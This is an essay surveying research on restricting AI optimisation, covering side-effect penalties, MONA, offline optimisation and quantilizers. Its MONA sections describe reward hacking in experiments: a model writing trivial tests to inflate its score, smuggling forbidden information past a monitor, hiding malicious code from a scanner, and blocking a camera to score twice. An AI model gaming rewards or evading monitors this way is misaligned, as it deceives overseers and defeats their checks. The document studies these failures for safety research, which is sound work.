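If the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the polluting plan gets a smaller penalty than the clean one, because the deaths it causes cancel out part of the cure's effect. For the same reason, the house-building system could keep the family out of its new house. Changing λ doesn't solve this, because a small λ permits both plans and favours the polluting one, while a large λ prevents the cure.

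Taylor and colleagues propose using cause and effect to tell which changes are intended. Changes that follow from achieving the goal, such as a family living in its new house, probably are, while those the system causes in some other way, such as the loss of the neighbours' houses, probably aren't. The last column of the table applies this idea by comparing each plan with a world in which the cure arrived by itself. The clean plan now has no penalty, and the polluting plan has a penalty for its 200 deaths. Doing nothing also scores badly, but it fails at the task anyway.

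Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this division is imperfect. A badly designed house may collapse on the family, which is a consequence of building it but isn't intended. Paying for materials isn't a consequence of the finished house, but people will usually accept it. In the medical case, if a cure destroyed patients' livers ten years later, the damage would count as a follow-on effect and get no penalty. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system ask its operator about effects of both kinds.

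The features in V also have to include whatever the system might damage. If they cover only people, pollution that kills every fish in the river adds nothing to the measured effect, which is Russell's problem again. People can add the fish, but then they are listing harms one at a time, as the burrito makers listed poisons. A capable system may also find ways to reduce the measured effect without reducing the real one. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that uses all its resources to discreetly keep bystanders from noticing what it does.

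Capping the resources a system can use is cruder but avoids some of these difficulties. Arbital describes systems for tasks that they can complete within limited space, time and effort. In the strawberry example, people could allow ten units of equipment and accept a failure rate of one in 1,000. The system could still use its resources in new ways, so a cap rules out fewer novel solutions than requiring familiar means would. But it won't stop a small step with large consequences, such as releasing a single organism that multiplies.

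### When free means are acceptable

People can reasonably leave the means free when the system can neither get credit for a bad result nor do harm while producing a good one, though these conditions are hard to meet.

People have to write the standard themselves, and it has to cover everything they want from the result. A theorem can meet this condition if its statement is short enough to read. A cure can meet it only in part, because a one-year trial can't show what the drug does after ten years. The system must also have no influence on the judge except through the result. Separate machines and independent checkers help with this, though the two bugs in July 2026 show that they don't guarantee it.

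The work has to take place where it can't affect anything that matters. Computation in a sandbox comes close, if somebody has confirmed that the sandbox is closed. Finally, people need to be able to check a result before they rely on it, and to undo the damage if the check was wrong. That is easier with papers, since OpenAI could withdraw three in a day, than with an organism that has spread, which nobody can withdraw.

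The antibiotic searches met these conditions until the work moved from computers to the laboratory. Krishnan and colleagues could use their programs to generate 29 million strange molecules without risk to anyone, because none of the molecules existed until chemists made them. After that, the researchers worked more cautiously, using conventional tests in laboratory cultures, human cells in dishes, and mice.

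The strawberry task can be divided the same way. A system could have complete freedom to design its biotechnology inside a computer, where a poor design would do no harm. But someone then has to build and run the machinery, and people can't tell from a perfect pair of strawberries what else it has released. They would have to judge the machinery before switching it on, perhaps by approving each step, even though it is unlike anything they have seen.

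## Can the means be restricted while the outcome is left open?

People can also restrict the means and accept whatever outcome results. Yudkowsky's conservative planner in the video game walks with the box, although it could fly, because the human players walked. Familiar steps can still lead to a new outcome, but a planner that only walks can't reach places that are inaccessible on foot.

Anyone watching the game can see how flying would get the box across the room, though, even if no player has ever flown. So people could require that they understand each step without requiring that it resemble earlier ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned this looser restriction into a training method.

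### Foresight from the overseer

"Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. The system optimises for the short term, while an overseer (a person or another AI system) looks further ahead and approves or disapproves of each step.

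MONA is meant to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, while multi-step hacks need at least two steps that wouldn't work separately, such as covering a camera and then doing what it was installed to record. Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step hacks are harder to detect, because early steps can interfere with how people evaluate later ones or lead to situations nobody has seen before.

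In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Many researchers try to widen the beam, whereas MONA removes the system's incentive to go outside it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose, in its current state sᵢ, the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

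Here r is the reward for one step, E is the expected value given how the system will act later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. An action that earns no reward now can still score well because it makes later rewards possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds long plans this way, including ones nobody foresaw.

A fully myopic system maximises only the first term, r(sᵢ, a). It has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off later, but it also has no incentive to do useful preparation. MONA fills this gap with a second reward, so the system maximises

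rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The system can still carry out long plans, but training encourages a preparatory step only if the overseer expects it to help.

The overseer doesn't have to think of a hack to prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that learns to make money online by sending malicious software, while a monitor scans its outgoing code. Ordinary training against the monitor may teach the system to compress the code so that the monitor misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code gets no extra reward unless the overseer sees a reason to prefer it.

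The MONA paper also proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to influence all its later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current step. That still includes an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model read a simple programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed.

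This arrangement is easy to exploit. One of the problems asks for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "True" passes them all, even though every test is correct.

Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both get full marks, and that the model's program passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the total reward is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for writing easy tests and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for writing thorough ones, so training favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, which is 0.1 in both cases, so training favours neither.

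The researchers ran each method ten times. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, which gave it a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the score on the held-back tests was higher. The model sometimes wrote easy tests during training under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced this.

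Both methods used the same feedback, including a reward for the first step. Researchers often contrast rewarding a system's results with process supervision, which rewards its individual steps. The experiment suggests that rewarding steps isn't enough by itself. If later rewards also count towards earlier steps, the system learns steps that look good and set up a high score.

The model was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to handicap it by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the same model to smuggle forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA didn't.

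In the third experiment, a system had to push a box into a hole on a small grid. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. If the system first blocked the camera with a box, the episode continued and the system could score twice. Each score added 1 to the total and each step subtracted 0.01. Since an episode lasted at most 50 steps, a second score always added more than the extra steps subtracted.

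Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the system optimised (its horizon) and how much random noise they added to the approval. With perfect approval, a system that optimised one step at a time did the task as intended, while one with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the system performed well without hacking. But in practice, someone would have to recognise the hack to know that the horizon was too long, and MONA is meant for cases where people can't recognise it.

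The perfect approval also came from a policy that already did the task as intended. So the grid shows that MONA can avoid a bad solution when the overseer knows a good one, but not whether it can find a good solution that the overseer doesn't know.

### Why approval can't wait for the results

An overseer who sees how a plan turned out before approving its steps might approve whatever came before a high score, including blocking the camera. The approval would then contain the same information as the later rewards, and MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning again.

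A milder version of this also failed in the loan experiment. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step and used the resulting score as approval. The model in training learned to pass hints to the frozen copy, and the forbidden information affected the decisions again.

The rule governs which steps get credit during training. It doesn't stop a system from observing results mid-task and responding to them. The overseer can also see what has happened so far when judging the next step. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, suggested in a reply to the blog post that for a system using a computer, the overseer should also see the immediate effect of each action.

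That leaves considerable room for discovery by experiment. Suppose a system proposes testing 22 strange molecules on bacteria in a dish. The overseer can understand why the test is worth doing without knowing which molecules will work. If one works, the system can propose studying it further, and the overseer can approve because of the result. A series of such steps could lead to a drug as unexpected as NG1. But MONA would miss a step whose value nobody can see until much later.

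### Move 37

AlphaGo's shoulder hit in its second game against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, was a step of this kind. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture quotes the professional player Fan Hui as saying that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Imitation alone would have made the move very unlikely, but self-play could reinforce unusual moves that led to wins. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind and he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

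Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a move because it can be rewarded for a win a hundred moves later. With MONA, an overseer would have had to recognise the move's value in advance, when even professional commentators took it for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

AlphaGo's designers could trust its reward for winning because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed reward, a baffling move might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect people to be able to tell the difference in general.

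People's understanding can also change. Fan Hui was puzzled at first but soon saw how the move connected with stones AlphaGo had already played. An overseer with more time, or with an explanation from the system, might have approved it. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and he won. A planner restricted only to steps that people can understand could at least have played Lee's move, since a person thought of it.

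### One step better than the expert

MONA can still do better than the people it learns from. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that a human expert would earn after it. The system then chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over from the next step. Because the expert's own choice is always one of the options, the system can match or improve on it at every step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much reward, on average, as the expert's. They describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement.

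The numbers below are invented to show where this stops.

| Action | Reward now | What the expert would earn afterwards | What a perfect player would earn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's usual choice | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| A small improvement | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| A move like Move 37 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The system adds the first two columns and gets 5, 7 and 2, so it picks the small improvement and beats the expert. It rejects the third action, which is the best one for a player who knows how to follow it up.

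If the approval were based on the last column instead, the system would pick the third action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy when approval reflects perfect play. But an overseer who could give such approval would already know the value of Move 37. Both theorems also assume exact approval and measure success by the same reward that may be flawed.

A system may also outperform its overseer because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. It could propose a new strategy and explain why it should work, or carry out understandable steps faster and on a larger scale than people can. The experiments provide little evidence on how far a system can outperform its overseer in these ways. In the test-writing experiment, the model that scored the tests had no instruction to be a bad programmer, so the system started out weaker than its overseer.

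### Trading novelty for evidence

Farquhar and colleagues describe a frontier between a system's capability for "novel excellence" and the strength of people's evidence that its actions will have good consequences. On the frontier, people can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. A system's position on it depends largely on how the overseer decides what to approve. They describe six ways of deciding, listed here with the safest first.

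| How the overseer judges a step | Steps that can get approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Those in plans the overseer could carry out | Very restrictive |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues | Those whose value the overseer can see | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those whose value the predictor can see | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
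| Finishes the task, in reality or in a simulator, and checks the score | Those that help the overseer score well | The system may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator | Most of the protection is gone |
| Lets the system finish the task in reality | Those that lead to a high score | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

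They expect the second way to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. It allows plans that the overseer couldn't have devised, as long as the overseer can follow them. They didn't measure how much novelty each way allows, so the order is based only on argument.

In 2025 the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on the systems of the time, because the dangers were still limited and better monitoring would be less burdensome. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

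### When every step looks good

MONA does not prevent harm from a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. A penalty for long programs removed the advantage of doing this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and it can't do unacceptable damage. But some steps are hard to divide. Switching on the machinery that makes the two strawberries is one step, and it may be the dangerous one. The overseer may also learn little from very short steps about the plan they belong to.

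Approved steps can also add up to a bad result. A Lean proof is valid if every step is valid, but actions in the world that are harmless individually can do damage in combination. MONA removes the incentive to search for damaging combinations, but a system could still find one by accident, with the overseer approving every step. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search, since long plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about likelihood, and they say they can't prove MONA rules out any class of hacks.

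Longer planning doesn't always bring more reward. In a small constructed decision problem, a system that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The short-sighted system happens to take the path that is best in the long run. In another problem, it could just as easily take a path that leads to a hack.

A system might also plan ahead because training doesn't always produce the goals that the reward encourages. If it ends up with a long-term goal, it could choose a step that commits it to pursuing that goal later. The discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a 2025 forum post, includes a similar worry that a method meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. The main objection to MONA in that discussion is that it would reduce capability too much.

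Approval also depends on what seems good to the overseer, which may differ from what is good. A commenter on the blog post asked whether systems would learn actions that impress the judges but don't accomplish anything. Shah gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking on "Book", so the system would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

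This answer works for ordinary mistakes by fairly weak systems, where the overseer can soon see that something went wrong. It is less convincing for a persuasive system. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting a system explain its step before the overseer judges it. This would help with unfamiliar solutions, but they acknowledge that it can make single-step hacking more likely. A system that can win approval for a solution like Move 37 by explaining it could also talk the overseer into approving a bad step.

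### Approval from an imperfect overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the camera grid with a learned model. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether a step belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, then used the difference between their predictions as approval.

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
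|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use the original paper's released data, so they confirm what it reported but aren't an independent rerun. The third row comes from Heath's own experiment, which used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath also ran most settings only once.

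The system with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it rarely did the task either. Heath points out that a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect weak training rather than safety. Longer training could improve performance or increase hacking. The result shows that avoiding hacks in this grid is easy if usefulness doesn't matter, and that the quality of the overseer's foresight will likely determine whether MONA is practical.

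*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require domain expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward gives the system something new to exploit. One remedy it describes is to value a position by the lowest of the rewards that follow instead of their sum, so that many steps that look good can't make up for a terrible one.

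Other developers get step-by-step feedback with less effort by working backwards from results. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that uses a task's outcome to estimate how much each step contributed. This helps when a system gets a reward only after a long series of actions, and it could credit a step that nobody understood at the time. MONA excludes this kind of feedback because it would also credit blocking the camera for contributing to the reward.

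## Do cautious methods find designs better than any they were shown?

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning both depend on trials during training, which aren't always practical. Making a new protein is expensive, and flying a badly designed aircraft is dangerous. In offline optimisation, the system has only a fixed table of old designs and their scores. It must propose a design that scores higher than all of them without testing anything along the way.

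Researchers can use this task to measure how much novelty a cautious method allows. Copying an example always fails because the system has to beat the best one, but the system also has only the examples to help it avoid bad designs.

### Why plain search finds overrated designs

The obvious approach is to train a model to predict a design's score and then look for the design with the highest prediction. If a design is a list of numbers, the system can use gradient ascent. It starts from an old design x and repeatedly makes the change

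x ← x + η × ∇f̂(x),

where f̂(x) is the predicted score, ∇f̂(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

A model can be very accurate on average and still ruin this search. Suppose there are a million designs with true scores between 0 and 100. The model predicts every score exactly, except for ten bad designs, which it scores at 150. Its average error is less than 0.002 points, but a search for the highest prediction will pick one of those ten. Protein engineers have the same problem when they search for proteins unlike those in their data, and a more thorough search makes it worse.

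### Marking down what the search finds

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed training the model to give lower scores to the designs that a search would find. Their method repeats two steps. It runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, starting from designs in the data, and collects the designs where the search ends. It then adjusts the model to reduce

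loss = ½ × (average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the examples) + α × (average of f̂ over the designs found by search − average of f̂ over the examples).

Here y is an example's true score. The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. The second part lowers the predictions for designs found by search and raises them for the examples. After training, the system starts from the best design in the data and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the model's predicted score.

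A new design can still outrank the examples because a neural network tends to make similar predictions for similar designs. An unfamiliar design can therefore keep a high prediction if it continues a pattern that runs through the examples. If the model could set each prediction separately, no new design could outrank the examples. With α = 2, an example that scored 10 would get a prediction of 12, because the loss is lowest at y + α. A design found by search has no recorded score to keep its prediction high, so training would keep lowering that prediction until the search went elsewhere.

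The coefficient α sets the level of caution. If it is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent. If it is very large, the search never leaves the data, like the rule that accepted only 3, 5, 13 and 19. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically. They choose a limit τ on how far the average prediction for designs found by search may exceed the average for the examples.

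Trabucco and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough α, the average predicted score of designs found by search is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly and relies on a simplified theory of how neural networks learn. The result is about an average, so the model may still overrate a particular design.

### Scores on Design-Bench

Design-Bench is a standard set of problems for offline optimisation. In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues tested conservative models on seven of its tasks, and their method was the best, or close to it, on four. On the task of setting the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot, it scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method.

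*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on five of the tasks. The system is given only part of a collection of designs. On the paper's scale, 0 is the worst design in the full collection and 1 is the best.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 |
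| Body of D'Kitty, a four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 |
| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 |
| DNA sequence of 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 |
| DNA sequence of 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 |

Conservative models beat the best design in the data on every task. Plain gradient ascent did slightly better than they did on three tasks, but on the two robots its final designs were worse than the best one it started with. It failed badly on the ant, where the conservative models did much better. But someone who can't test designs doesn't know in advance whether plain gradient ascent will work on their task.

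These scores make all the methods look better than they are. Each method proposes 128 designs and the benchmark reports only the best one, which somebody could find only by testing all 128. That is reasonable for DNA in a laboratory, but not if one bad design could kill someone. The superconductor scores come from a model trained on measurements, so nobody has made the top-scoring materials.

### When is a table of examples enough?

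People can choose good sites for phone masts if they can check how many homes any set of sites would reach. Suppose they may build ten masts and want to reach as many homes as possible. They can choose the sites one at a time, always adding the one that reaches the most new homes. This greedy method always reaches at least 63% as many homes as the best possible choice.

Finding a good new choice of sites may be impossible if people have only a table of past choices and the number of homes each one reached. Qian and colleagues review proofs by Eric Balkanski and others that, for problems of this type, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result from a reasonable number of examples. A model can still learn from the same table to predict the results of most choices well. But the best choice depends on a hidden grouping of the sites, and the examples look almost the same whatever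 that grouping is. So a model that is accurate on average may not be enough for offline optimisation, however cautiously people use it.

Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the path of the search is enough for some problems. They require that

(1 − β) × f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + β) × f(x)

for every design x that the search evaluates, where f is the true score and β is the largest relative error. The model can be badly wrong everywhere else. For the greedy method with k masts, writing r for (1 − β)/(1 + β), the result is at least this share of the best possible one:

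(r/k) / (1 − r(1 − 1/k)) × (1 − rᵏ(1 − 1/k)ᵏ).

For ten masts, this gives 65% if the predictions are perfect, 59% if they are within 1%, and only 30% if they are within 10%. Small errors add up because each choice builds on the previous ones. The search must also evaluate many sites it doesn't choose, so the model's predictions have to be accurate for those too.

The theorem gives a reason to train a model on the designs its own search reaches, as conservative models do. But confirming the theorem's condition requires the true scores along the search path, which the data may lack.

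In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that models should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. Suppose two designs have true scores of 80 and 90. A model that predicts 60 and 70 is off by 20 points each time but still ranks the better design higher. A model that predicts 86 and 84 is off by only 6 points each time but ranks the worse design higher. Their method, DAR, focuses on the most important comparison by training the model to rank the top fifth of the examples above the rest.

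Lyu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how often a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. The bound grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data. The theorem doesn't prove their conclusion that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions when this distance is large, because the true error may be far below an upper bound. Their proof adds a term as large as the greatest distance between any two examples, so the bound may be very loose.

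An experiment with DAR gives more direct support. The models trained on only the worst 60% of points from a standard test function with two inputs and three equally high peaks. An ordinary model predicted too flat a surface and missed the peaks, while DAR recovered all three. But every model made more ranking errors as the test included points further from the training data.

Qian and colleagues' own method, UGTL, learns how designs improve. It links examples into paths of 64 designs, each close to the one before, that tend to lead from low scores to high ones. It then trains a diffusion model on the paths that improve the most. To propose designs unlike those in the data, it gives the model the first half of a recorded path and has it continue the trend toward a target score 1.3 or 1.5 times the best in the data.

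DAR and UGTL both average about 0.82 on the five tasks, compared with 0.78 for conservative models, 0.65 for plain gradient ascent and 0.55 for the best designs in the data. Neither method directly penalizes unfamiliar designs. They outperform conservative models because they learn more from the same examples.

### A new route from old steps

Many tasks require a series of decisions instead of a single design. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from recordings of past behaviour. The policy can do better than the recorded behaviour by combining parts of it.

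Suppose a maze has a reward of 10 points in room C, and each move loses 1 point. In one recording, a person walked from A to B and then to D, a dead end, and scored −2. In another, a person walked from E through F and B to C, and scored 7. Nobody has gone from A to C. A learning system can work backwards from the end of each recording, adding the points for a move to the value of the best recorded move that could follow it.

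| Recorded move | Points for the move | Value of the best next move | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to D | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B to C | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A to B | −1 | 9 | 8 |

The best plan from A is to go to B and then to C. It scores 8, which is better than either recording, although every move in it appears in the recordings. A system that imitated the only recorded route from A would reach the dead end.

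Joining the recordings works only if B is the same situation in both. If the second person was carrying a key to the door between B and C, someone who comes from A without the key will find the door locked. So the description of a situation must include everything that affects what happens next.

### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose room A also has a door that nobody has opened. It might lead straight to C or to a pit. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's estimated value. If the estimate is 8 ± 0.5 for the route through B and 9 ± 20 for the door, the adjusted values are 7.5 and −11, so the system goes through B.

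A short calculation shows what this guarantees. Let V(π) be the true value of a plan π, V̂(π) its estimated value, and u(π) the largest possible error in the estimate. The system picks the plan π* with the highest V̂ − u. Then, for any other plan π,

V(π*) ≥ V̂(π*) − u(π*) ≥ V̂(π) − u(π) ≥ V(π) − 2u(π).

The system therefore does at most 2u(π) worse than any plan π. It can do at most 1 point worse than the route through B, but it could do up to 40 points worse than the door, so the guarantee is very weak there. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for sequential decisions, where the uncertainty adds up over the steps of the best policy.

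Pessimism can be useful even if the data don't cover every plan. If they cover one excellent plan well, the system will do almost as well as that plan, even if nobody has carried it out from start to finish. But if the only excellent plan requires an action nobody has tried, pessimism gives no reason to expect that the system will find it. The guarantee also requires reliable values of u, which are hard to obtain for unfamiliar actions.

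### Planning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether pessimism is always the right principle. They start with an example of two slot machines, where machine 0 pays out half the time in the recorded data and nobody has tried machine 1. A system with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays machine 0 forever.

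The proposed alternative is a Bayesian method, which uses many models of the world that fit the data and looks for a policy that does well on average across them rather than in the worst case. The policy also bases each action on what has happened so far, so it can try machine 1 and adjust to the result.

Suppose the system has 100 plays and uses the first ten to try machine 1. If machine 1 pays out 90% of the time, the system stays with it and wins about 90 times, compared with 50 for the cautious system. If machine 1 pays out only 10% of the time, the system goes back to machine 0 and wins about 46 times. The trial therefore gains about 40 wins in the good case and loses about 4 in the bad one. This argument holds only when a bad trial does little harm, so it doesn't apply if the untried action might be poisonous.

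Ni and colleagues' method for larger tasks, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the world on the recordings. It repeatedly picks one, simulates a long series of actions in it, often several hundred steps, and trains the policy on the result. A system that simulates only a few steps has to rely on an estimate of all later rewards, and such estimates tend to be too high. Penalties usually solve this problem, but long simulations also help because they give the estimate less weight. If each step reduces the weight of later rewards by 1%, the estimate still counts for 95% of its value after five steps, but for only 13% after 200.

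NEUBAY is still cautious in another way, because it ends a simulated series if its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. The policy may try unfamiliar actions, but the method doesn't rely on predictions very far from the data. When Ni and colleagues tightened this cut-off to exclude the most uncertain tenth of the recorded situations, the average score on 12 datasets fell from 80 to 23, because the shorter series brought back the inflated estimates.

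NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets from simulated robots. Random behaviour scores about 0 on these benchmarks, and an expert scores about 100.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

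The best cautious method had a higher average than NEUBAY on all four benchmarks. NEUBAY set new records on seven individual datasets, and its advantage was statistically significant on three. It was among the best methods on five of the seven datasets with medium-quality behaviour and fairly broad coverage, five of the 11 with low-quality behaviour, and only three of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues suggest adding the penalty back when safety is critical.

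Adding a penalty to NEUBAY tests the penalty's effect directly. On the 12 datasets in the first row, a small penalty made almost no difference on average, while the largest reduced the average score from 80 to 57. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one dataset from a hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but in the mazes every penalty tested made the results much worse.

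These comparisons are also not strictly offline. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset based on the finished policy's performance in the real simulator, which they describe as common practice in the field. Someone who can't run such tests would have to choose the level of caution without seeing its effect.

One response is to wait until the system is in use to decide how cautious it should be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains several policies on the same recordings, some to seek high predicted reward and others to avoid uncertainty. In the paper's first experiments, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the robot's environment and rewards. The method therefore keeps a range of policies,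 chooses among them at each step and continues to train them. But it learns which policy suits a new task by acting in the world, where mistakes may do harm.

### How far past the data?

Cautious methods have done much better than the best examples they were shown in some tasks. One cautious method in Ni and colleagues' comparison learned from recordings of a simulated cheetah moving at random and reached a score of 45, almost halfway to expert performance. Random movement includes some useful steps, and the system can learn which ones to combine.

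The DNA results also depend on recombination. The data contain 32,898 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible eight-letter sequences, about half. A high-scoring new sequence puts four familiar letters in a new order, and thousands of similar sequences are already in the data. A box-shaped boundary would probably accept such a sequence, but a bare list of examples would reject it.

The robot tasks allow new proportions, but only within a fixed description. For example, a search over the 60 numbers that describe the ant's body can't add a part those numbers don't cover. Better designs were also already known and withheld when the benchmark was built. Someone looking for a real breakthrough can't be sure that a better design exists near the data.

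In Qian and colleagues' comparison, a score above 1 beats the whole collection, including the designs that the system didn't see. The only such score was the 1.71 that CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that maximised the model's predictions without any special caution, averaged on the ant. Conservative models scored 0.92 on the same robot, but the results of CMA-ES varied widely from run to run. On the other robot it scored 0.73, well below the 0.88 of the best design in the data. A team that can safely test its designs and discard the failures might accept that risk, but a team that has to use the first design it gets would do better with the cautious method.

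## How much novelty is possible while staying close to trusted behaviour?

Offline methods keep a new design close to a table of old ones. A system can also keep its behaviour close to a base policy, either a way of acting that people trust or a model that imitates one. The base policy gives each possible action a probability, usually a very low one for a breakthrough. We can use that probability to calculate how much safety the system gives up by allowing the breakthrough.

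### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. Her example of the problem is a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer for this task could start from the plans that human traders might follow. It ranks them by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how likely a trader would be to follow it. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the most profitable plan that any trader might conceivably follow.

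A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so it is at most ten times as likely as the base policy to take any particular action. If D(a) is the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. Suppose each action does some amount of harm, which is never negative. If we multiply both sides by that harm and add up over all actions, we get

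expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

This holds even if nobody can define harm, as long as the base policy causes little of it on average. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. In its example, a system that has to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to do such things if the base policy rarely does them, but a real cure may be just as rare under that policy.

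### A one-in-a-billion cure

Suppose the base policy would find a cure for Parkinson's disease once in a billion attempts, and the cure scores higher than everything else. The quantilizer then finds it with probability 10⁻⁹/q. To find it at least half the time, q can be at most two in a billion, so the bound on expected harm rises to at least 500 million times the base policy's expected harm.

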